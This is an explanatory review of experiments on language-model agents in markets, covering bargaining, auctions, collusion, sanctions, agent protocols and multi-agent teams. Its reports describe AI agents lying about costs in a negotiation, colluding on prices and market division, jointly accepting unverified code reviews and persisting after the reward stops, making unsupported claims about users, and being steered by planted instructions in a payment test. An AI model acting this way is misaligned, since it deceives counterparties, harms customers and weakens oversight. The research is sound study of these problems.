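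With two messages, GPT-5.1 matched the theoretical prediction almost exactly. Sellers kept 97.3% of the gains when they spoke first and 0.4% when the buyer did. The prediction is the same for six messages, but the sellers' shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Grok 4.7 stayed closer to the prediction, with 98.7% and 17.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains almost equally. The order of moves largely decided the division in the shortest negotiations, and the choice of model mattered more in longer ones. Speaking first could even outweigh better information, as the second speaker sometimes got less than its opponent when only the second speaker had the exact numbers.

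Secrecy was most harmful when there was little to gain from trade, which fits Myerson and Satterthwaite's main example, where the least valuable trades are the ones lost. In experiments with mixed pairs of models, full disclosure raised the average score for all six pairs, by between 0.08 and 0.78, when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by 15 or less. When the gap was more than 35, full disclosure lowered the score for all three pairs that included GPT-5.1.

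In one failed negotiation, two agents missed a small gain from trade. The item cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer, and neither agent knew the other's number. The buyer, GPT-5.1, offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that this price would bring a profit of 2.6 and that it should push for more. It then rejected 26 in the last message, so both agents got nothing.

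### Why the auction broke down

Exact values were most harmful in the third game, a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below its asking price.

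Nine of the ten models achieved a smaller share of the possible gains when the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs than when they knew only everyone's rank. Copies of Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4% of the possible gains when they knew the ranks but only 62.1% when they knew the exact numbers. For copies of Opus 5.5, the share dropped from 94.6% to 64.1%.

Suppose a seller's cost is 20 and the matching buyer's value is 80. If neither knows the other's number, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask 30, and they trade at 50. If both know the numbers, the buyer might bid 25 because the seller would still profit at that price, and the seller might ask 75 because the buyer would still profit. They would then lose a trade worth 60. Any price between 20 and 80 would be an equilibrium if both named it, but they cannot discuss which one to name.

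The auction also finds most of the good trades itself. At both levels of disclosure, the pairs it formed could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, so exact values could do almost nothing to improve the pairing and could only affect what the agents demanded. Exact values helped Sonnet 5 in the trading game because the agents there had to find the exchange themselves. In the auction, Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains fell slightly with exact values, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

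The damage to Opus 5.5 depended on this protocol as well as on the information. When it had the same kind of information but could bargain over six messages, it usually reached a nearly equal division. A different pricing rule might also have prevented the breakdown. In McAfee's double auction, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, so an agent gains nothing from knowing the others' values as long as the agents don't collude. Erdogan and colleagues did not test such a rule, and they asked for low reasoning effort in all the main experiments. Agents that think for longer might foresee that tough bids on both sides will prevent a trade.

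### Rules for the conversation

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A2A specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages, but it has no rules for producing efficient or fair agreements. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) wrote bargaining and auction rules in A2A's message format and added a program that rejects any message that breaks those rules.

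In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, while agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75% of the maximum. Two small Llama models bargained 30 times under each of three conditions: free conversation, the structured format, and the structured format with the checking program.

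| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Structured format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Structured format with checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

The figures are average shares of the maximum value when the agents agreed. In free conversation, both models did little better than an equal split. The structured format raised Scout's average but barely changed the 8B model's. Adding the checking program made both models' results more consistent. Agreement rates changed little because they were already above 90% in free conversation. Albayaydh and Zhao read the 8B model's three apparent failures and found that two were agreements their software had missed.

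A second-price auction separated the models more clearly. The three bidders had values of 40, 65 and 90. Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while the 8B model's was 90 in only one and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, because all of these bids were above 65. If a rival had valued the item at 85 and bid honestly, a bid of 75 would have lost. An operator that checked only who won would miss the difference between the models until a rival's bid came closer to 90.

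Larger models also reach agreement more easily than they find good terms. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested negotiations over several terms at once. No model ran out of time in more than 8.2% of its negotiations, and negotiations lasted three to seven rounds on average. But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3, far below the theoretical maximum, because the agents settled without using many of the available trade-offs.

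The order in which offers arrive can matter more than their terms. In 2025, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses and deal with the businesses' agents. The strongest models came close to the best possible welfare only under ideal search conditions, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Businesses in such a market would do better to invest in speed than in their products. A platform could weaken this incentive by holding all offers until a deadline and presenting them in random order, though agents might still favour whichever offer they read first.

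### A mediator who sees the values

If exact values help agents both find good trades and exploit each other, a designer could reveal those values only to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in 30 markets of the trading game where agent B had more scope to extract gains. A third copy of the same model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade, which the two agents privately accepted or rejected.

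The mediator achieved nearly the maximum for all four models tested when it had exact values. When it had only rankings, or no information about values, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn from each other's offers while the mediator had to guess. These results suggest that a mediator is worth having only if it is well informed. The comparison changed the objective and the protocol as well as who saw the values, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from secrecy.

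The experimenters gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator that had to ask a buyer and a seller for their values would still be subject to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. In Project Deal, Claude had already interviewed the sellers about the prices they wanted, and a mediator could have used their answers. However, the sellers might have named higher prices if they had known their answers could be used this way.

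## Collusion between agents and the enforcement of rules

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can undo a rule that works well in any single round. Suppose two agents each value an hour of computing time at 10, and an operator sells one hour after another by second-price auction. If both bid honestly, the price is 10 every time and neither agent gains anything. They do better by taking turns, with agent 1 bidding 10 and agent 2 bidding 0 in odd hours, and the reverse in even hours. Each agent then gets an hour worth 10 for free every second round, and the operator earns nothing.

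Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy in each single auction. But agent 2 loses nothing by bidding 0 in an odd hour, because it could only win by paying agent 1's bid of 10. As with the joint bids that defeat VCG, neither agent can gain by breaking the agreement alone. Collusion is harder if winners pay their own bids. Agent 1 then has to bid close to 0 to get the hour cheaply, and agent 2 could outbid it by a cent and gain almost 10, so the agents would need a way to punish whoever breaks the agreement.

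### How patient the agents must be

Suppose two sellers each earn 50 a round while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 90 in that round, but from then on both charge competitive prices and earn 20 each. With a discount factor of δ, colluding forever is worth 50/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 90 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if

50 ≥ 90(1 − δ) + 20δ,

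so δ must be at least 40/70, or about 0.57. Both sellers have to be this patient, since either can end the arrangement. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. If both sellers know which round is the last, the arrangement unravels. Nobody can punish undercutting in the last round, so both undercut then, which leaves nothing to lose by undercutting in the round before, and so on back to the start.

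Sellers also have to notice that a rival has undercut them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a seller who detects undercutting with probability ρ, which makes the threshold in this example 40/(40 + 30ρ). The threshold rises to 0.73 if sellers notice half the time and to 0.84 if they notice a quarter of the time. A designer can therefore discourage this kind of collusion by not publishing individual prices. Hiding bids would not stop the two agents that take turns in the second-price auction, because neither can gain by cheating.

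### How large the fine must be

A designer can also make collusion unprofitable. In the example, colluding adds 30 a round to the 20 each seller would earn under competition. If an enforcer catches a quarter of the colluding rounds and fines each seller S, colluding costs each seller an average of S/4 a round, so the fine must exceed 120. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the general condition that the chance of a sanction times its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding.

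A fine limited to the round's profit of 50 would cancel the gain from colluding only if the enforcer caught at least 60% of the colluding rounds. But a fine that cancels only part of the gain can still help. A fine of 60 lowers the average payoff from colluding to 35. If the enforcer fines only rounds in which both sellers collude, the patience threshold rises from 0.57 to 55/70, or 0.79, and sellers less patient than that will undercut each other.

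### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used to test Q-learning. Two copies of GPT-4 each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, but did not know the demand formula and could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

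GPT-4 charged well above the competitive price of about 1.47 under both sets of instructions tested. One set repeated that the goal was profit, and the other stated that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The profit-focused instructions led to higher prices, sometimes above the 1.92 that would maximise the firms' joint profit, and brought total profits close to the monopoly level. The agents reached these levels within 300 rounds, whereas Q-learning had taken about 850,000.

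The agents wrote plans between rounds, some of which warned against price wars. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

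Telling agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit barely changed the average price, which was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under otherwise similar instructions, although in theory less patient agents collude less. Price wars were 1.7 times as likely to come up in the agents' plans, perhaps because the new wording drew attention to the future.

In February 2026, two copies of a newer model, GPT-5.2, received the instructions that had brought GPT-4 close to monopoly profits. They charged 1.79 on average and earned a little under half of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition. Fish and colleagues also found that the wording of instructions mattered in repeated auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. When the instructions stressed that lower bids bring higher profits, two GPT-4 bidders each kept 11.5% of the item's value on average, so the seller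 received about 23% less than it would have under competition. The bidders kept less than 1% each when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more auctions.

### Dividing a market

Firms can also collude by not selling the products their rivals sell. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that firms run by language models did this in a *Cournot market*, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

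In that study, the price of each of two products was 100 minus half the total quantity. Suppose firm 1 makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while firm 2's costs are reversed. Under competition, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, the most profitable quantity is 60 units, the price is 70, and each firm earns 1,800 a round. A firm that breaks this division by also selling 20 units of the other product earns 2,000 a round until its rival responds. The patience threshold is therefore 200/556, or 0.36, so even fairly impatient firms can keep to the division.

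Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used this kind of market to compare three regimes in their Institutional AI experiment, published in January 2026. The first had no rules against collusion. Under the second, every prompt contained a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production to raise prices. The third enforced sanctions through a *governance graph*, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them.

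A firm starts as active and can move to a warning, to fines, and finally to suspension from the market. One program checks the public record of quantities for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together or each specialising in one product. A second program applies only the sanctions that the graph allows, and logs each one. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Warnings and suspensions expire, and firms can earn credits towards lower fines by competing for two rounds in a row.

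In the worked example, dividing the market adds about 356 to a firm's profit. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 takes 630, so it deters the firm only if it applies in at least 56% of colluding rounds. A 100% fine needs to apply in only 20% of them.

The experimenters paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six ways and ran each pairing 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market exceeded their levels under competition.

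| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mild collusion (score of 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings, mostly by correcting firms after they had started to collude, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or sanction. The programs issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times.

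The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Under the third regime, each firm also received a notice every round with its own status, its rival's status and advice to diversify across products. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The detection program also used some of the same measures as the final score, so the firms were partly responding to the test the experimenters used to judge them. Total profit was 16% lower than with no rules, but the drop includes the fines, so customers may have gained less than it suggests.

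### Whether a written ban can work

The written ban had no reliable effect across the six pairings. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's average score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

In a pricing market, however, Keppo and colleagues found that instructing GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion sharply lowered its prices. Two patient copies charged 57% more than the competitive price without the instruction and 29% less with it. The researchers ran each version only five times, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

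The two markets may explain the disagreement. An agent that wants to avoid colluding on price can lower its price. In the Cournot market, the ban forbade firms to specialise, but each had an ordinary reason to do so because it could make one product more cheaply than its rival. The pricing agents also set their prices too low, charging about 1.04 for a product that cost 1, which left them almost no profit. A seller would have little reason to instruct its own agent not to collude, and a marketplace might not be able to check whether it had.

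### Where collusion breaks down

Keppo and colleagues also tested how well collusion survives when agents differ. Their main experiments used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters in a version of the same pricing market. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. A patient agent had a discount factor of 0.95, and a short-sighted one was told to care only about the current round.

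| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent | 1.58 | 8% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

These results mostly fit the theory. Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, though prices stayed somewhat above the competitive level. Differences in model size barely mattered, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price. GPT-5-mini's collusion was also less fragile, with prices still 36% above the competitive level when one agent was short-sighted and 42% above when one could not see its rival's prices.

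More sellers usually make collusion harder, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Three sellers charged 2.00, the price a single owner of all three firms would charge. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, and by the end the lowest price was 1.51. Keppo and colleagues count this as 3% above the competitive price, but they use the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, five competing sellers would charge only about 1.31, so even the lowest price was about 15% above the competitive price.

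### Whether anyone punishes

High prices can also come from habit, without either seller threatening the other. In one of these runs, the seller that could not see its rival's prices chose 1.60 early and stayed there, while its rival settled at 1.55.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for threats by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their baseline is a firm that cares only about its current profit, which also lowers its price when its rival does, by about 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut. They count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than this and makes the cut unprofitable.

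They applied the test to small language models trained by reinforcement learning. A model trained against a rival that copies its last price learned to keep its price high. Two copies of this model earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when one cut its price by 10%, the cut was profitable because the other had not learned to punish it and did nothing.

Another model trained against a rival that often undercut it. It learned to match the rival's price cuts, and two copies of it also earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But this time each copy matched a 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money. This result appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even in those runs cuts of up to 5% were usually profitable. None of the trained language models learned on their own to start the longer price war that would have stopped the cheating rival, probably because they so rarely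 tried it. Each run of the main model tried it between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to undercutting.

Prices and profits alone can't distinguish these two pairs. Correlations between prices can also mislead. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to lower its price after its rival did, but Tran and Yu found a similar pattern in a model told to care only about the current round. Of the pricing agents they tested without further training or instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, matching a 10% cut in full. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

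If nobody punishes undercutting, a designer may be able to bring prices down just by admitting a new seller that tries lower prices, or by showing the existing sellers what a lower price would earn. If the sellers match each other's cuts, undercutting is unprofitable, and the designer has to change the payoffs.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Changing the payoffs may not be enough to stop collusion between agents that have colluded before. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's analysis of code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the messages were too short to hold one. Agents earned 10 points for a correct verdict, so accepting the work usually earned them the points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted without the log.

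Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows how often 15 pairs of each model kept colluding.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
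| Penalty of 10 points, with the violation explained | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion and memory sustained it. The penalties are a weak test of deterrence because a penalty of 10 only cancels the reward for correctly accepting good work, and a larger one might have worked better. An explanation made a difference to GPT-6-Luna, which suggests that agents also need to be told what a sanction is for.

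Replacing one agent in a colluding pair only partly stopped the collusion. Without a reward, the new agent always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one new agent colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini pairs, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, even when both agents were new.

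These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, since Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The agents also had access to their entire history, and an agent with a shorter or summarised memory might stop colluding sooner.

### When cooperation looks like collusion

Nobody could follow the rule, so accepting a good summary was a sensible response, and Cahyono calls the start of the behaviour a reasonable adaptation. When he let the agents send complete logs, they began checking the work properly. He then planted faulty work, and the agents with a history of colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Correcting the rule worked better than any of the penalties and did not require catching a violation first.

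The Cournot experiment has a similar problem, because its score measures specialisation rather than harm. In the 2024 study, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the costs and demand in the worked example, each firm would then earn about 1,438, slightly less than under competition. Customers would pay 57.50 instead of 63.33, and the cheaper producer would make nearly all of each product. This outcome would still score as severe collusion. An enforcer should also look at prices before fining firms for specialising.

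Mistaken fines are unfair and also weaken deterrence. The sellers in the earlier example gain 30 a round by colluding and face a one-in-four chance of a fine. If the enforcer also fines honest sellers 5% of the time, honesty reduces the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must rise from 120 to 150. Honest sellers would then lose 7.50 a round on average, more than a third of their competitive profit of 20, and some would do better to leave the market.

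The enforcer also needs the right incentives. If it keeps the fines, it earns nothing once everyone competes, so it gains by letting some collusion continue or by fining honest sellers. If the sellers pay for it, they can choose an enforcer that rarely finds collusion. A fixed fee from both buyers and sellers would reduce both problems. The public graph and log in the Institutional AI experiment also let outsiders check whether each sanction followed the published rules. They would still have to judge whether those rules identify collusion correctly.

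## Deployed agent systems and the assumptions of the theory

Published rules and fines matter only where agents interact under them, and few of the agents now in use seem to. In one common arrangement, a single company owns all the agents, and a supervising agent, or *orchestrator*, divides a job, hands out the parts and combines the results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes this as usual in software for building agent teams. Dougherty, a developer, complains in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (2026) that even state-of-the-art multi-agent workflows still run on a single machine. Because the orchestrator assigns the work, there is no auction or vote.

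Consumer agents serve many different people. OpenAI's Dots are assistants that keep working between conversations, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents them as a rival to Meta's Muse. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced their wider release on 2 December 2026, a Dot might look for a cheaper internet deal or watch for flats within a budget. Dots acting for different users could easily compete for the same flat.

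A person still has to approve an agent's purchases. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, gives a Dot, an AI agent, a payment token in place of the user's card details. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI wants users to delegate more over time, while some retailers ban agents altogether.

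### What the protocols specify

Agents from different companies need a shared way to find each other, exchange messages and pay. Several open standards cover parts of this:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent finds and uses tools and data |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed proof of what a user authorised |
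| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The steps of a checkout |
| x402 | Payment for a web resource without an account |
| ERC-8004 (draft) | Public registries of agents' identities, reputations and checked work |

Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, the first stable version dates from March 2026, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation that August. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a message and gets back either an answer or a task that it can track and cancel. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* lists four kinds of object (cards, messages, tasks and task notification settings), none of which is a bid, a ballot or a price. An early version of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes negotiation among the protocol's goals,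 but only over whether to exchange text, files or structured data.

It is unclear how much agents use A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports support from over 150 organisations and production use in supply chains and financial services. Dougherty, who likes the protocol, says usage remains low. Both could be right, since a company can back a standard without sending much traffic through it.

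The payment standards record who agreed to what. Under AP2, a purchase involves three signed documents, covering the user's intent, the cart's contents and the payment. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, defines how an agent creates, updates, completes or cancels a checkout. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) concludes that both protocols strengthen the record of what an agent executed and who authorised it. With x402, a server responds to a request with a price, the agent signs a payment and resends the request, and a third party settles the payment before the server delivers.

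Aldridge argues that these standards do not address the basic economic question of who gets a resource when many agents want it. The claim rests on a comparison of only MCP, x402 and ERC-8004, but it seems to hold for A2A and the checkout protocols too. A2A's four objects contain no allocation rule, and a checkout handles one buyer's order at a time. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) likewise assigns commercial decisions to the merchant and uses the protocols only to exchange them.

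Voting rules are missing too. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked five specifications, including those of MCP and A2A, and found no voting procedure in any. The closest thing to a mechanism was in an IBM protocol, which defines proposals, counteroffers, acceptances and rejections that two agents could use to bargain.

Aldridge is right about the shared standards, but that doesn't mean agents deal with each other without any rule. If a shop has one item left and its software serves requests in order, the fastest agent gets it. First come, first served is an allocation rule, and often a poor one, because it rewards speed over need. A better rule wouldn't require a new protocol, since A2A allows extensions, and Albayaydh and Zhao have already written auction and bargaining rules in its message format. But there is no agreement on which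 rule to use. Aldridge designed a matching procedure for agents and is affiliated with a company developing a trading venue, and so has an interest in which rule is chosen.

### Which assumptions hold

The theory assumes a known list of possible outcomes. An operator selling hours on a machine can write that list, but agents that deal in ordinary language can add outcomes nobody listed. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a fully booked clinic where agents were supposed to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. Some agents instead offered a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Purchases have a similar gap, because neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol specifies whether the product delivered is the one shown on the page. The assumption is therefore safe for standard goods such as computing time but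 doubtful for most services.

Stable preferences are a harder requirement to meet. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that people can't fully state what they want and that an agent may misread what they do state. Someone selling a house mostly trades price against speed, but a buyer weighs location, commute, schools, layout and resale value, and small errors in reporting each of these can add up. A strategy-proof auction protects a principal who knows what the house is worth to them, but it doesn't help them work out that value.

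The theory also treats agent and principal as one participant, which requires the agent to be faithful. There is plenty of evidence that agents aren't always faithful. When Paliskara and colleagues had Claude agents arrange group orders and bookings, in more than half of the runs the agents made claims about people that their information didn't support. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models tested, was also the judge. Outsiders can also corrupt an agent. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* cites a test of AP2 in which planted instructions influenced the agent before anything was signed, so the signatures were valid but authorized a purchase the attacker had shaped.

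Assuming that each participant has one identity is reasonable only within a single platform. A member of a ChatGPT Business workspace can create one personal Dot, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The same person could also use another company's agent, and a market open to both agents would need to recognise that they belong to one person to prevent false-name bidding. ERC-8004 gives each agent a token that identifies the agent but not the person behind it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the data company Eon report that the A2A protocol also doesn't carry the identity of the person making a request.

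The assumption that agents can transfer money is becoming more realistic, since agents can now pay shops and websites. But many auctions among agents would need frequent small payments, and users won't scan a fingerprint to approve each one. Where colleagues share a computing budget or patients share a calendar, paying for priority may be unwelcome or improper. Those settings need matching procedures or voting rules instead.

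Finally, the designer must follow the announced rules. An operator that promises a second-price auction but invents a rival bid removes the reason to bid honestly, and the bidders may never find out. The protocols do little to help them check. Kang and Diponegoro found only partial support for audits in MCP and ERC-8004 and none in A2A. AP2's signatures can show that a buyer approved a price, but not how the seller set it.

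### Teams that share a goal

An owner might hope to avoid these problems by giving every agent the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether such a team behaves like a single agent running on the same model. In the main task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000.

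These goals conflict. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient, while an average of $1,000 per patient pays for treating only 14. The experimenters wanted to see which goal would go unmet.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part and couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught on average 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with the older Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to trade off views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An owner therefore can't predict a team's behaviour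 from tests of its members, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice missed patients, and fix the problem when they noticed it. Across the models, a single agent's programs caught about 24 points more cases than a team's. The difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for whether anyone had run tests, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

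This explanation fits the sepsis task better than the recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The labels also came from a model that was given each run's final result before it read the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for every label, but having the result could still have influenced what it looked for.

Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work and name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back to the single-agent range. It left only small gaps on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

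These agents had no opposing interests for payments to reconcile, but they did need someone with the job and the authority to check the whole. The experiments used only Claude models and measured success by whether a team made the same trade-off as a single agent, though the single agent's trade-off isn't necessarily the right one.

### One agent each or one for everybody

Paliskara and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which every user has different goals. They compared a single coordinator serving all the users with teams of agents, one per user, that could communicate. The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show shares of the best achievable value, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

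| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget for AI use | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

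The causes differed. In the shared-budget setting, larger teams contained more agents that did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient and still booked a later day. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request arrived before that agent ordered in only about half to two thirds of cases.

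Different remedies also worked for the budget teams and the group orders. Adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value raised the budget teams' results above the coordinator's when there were four or eight users. Putting one agent in charge of checkout did not help the group orders. In reruns of failed Opus 5 orders, 47% honoured the request with one agent in charge and 46% with no change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73%.

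The comparison favors the coordinator because the experimenters based each job's value on the simulated users' own descriptions of their deadlines and the consequences of missing them. Real researchers who knew that a coordinator ranked jobs this way would have a reason to call every deadline critical, just as the three agents had a reason to report 100 for the free computing hour. A coordinator solves the communication problem but doesn't give users a reason to report truthfully.

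### Building an economy for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* for designing the markets where agents trade before such markets emerge by accident. They call any such market a *sandbox economy*, which can be more or less separate from the human economy. Separation matters because agents trade faster than people can supervise. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. If agents traded in their own currency, with controls on converting it into ordinary money, a similar crash might do less damage to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, so designers have to decide how much exchange with the human economy to allow.

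Their proposal for fairness comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of virtual currency, and the users' agents bid for shared resources. The result should pass an *envy test*, meaning no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Suppose two users get 100 credits each, and their agents bid for a night slot and a day slot on a shared machine. User 1 buys the night slot for 60 credits and has 40 left, while user 2 buys the day slot for 20 and has 80 left. Neither envies the other if the night slot is worth at least 40 credits more than the day slot to user 1 and at most 40 credits more to user 2.

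Equal credits are attractive because they keep differences in wealth from affecting the outcome. When agents bid dollars, a rich user with a trivial job can outbid a poor user with an urgent one. With equal credits, a high bid means that the user is willing to give up other things the credits could buy. This works only if there are other things to buy. If credits expire after a single auction for one slot, leftover credits are worthless, so every agent bids all 100 and the outcome is a lottery again. If users can sell credits for cash, wealth also affects the outcome again.

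Tomašev and colleagues add that more capable agents may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents have no say. Equal credits would also give users a reason to register twice.

### Asking for more, or for less

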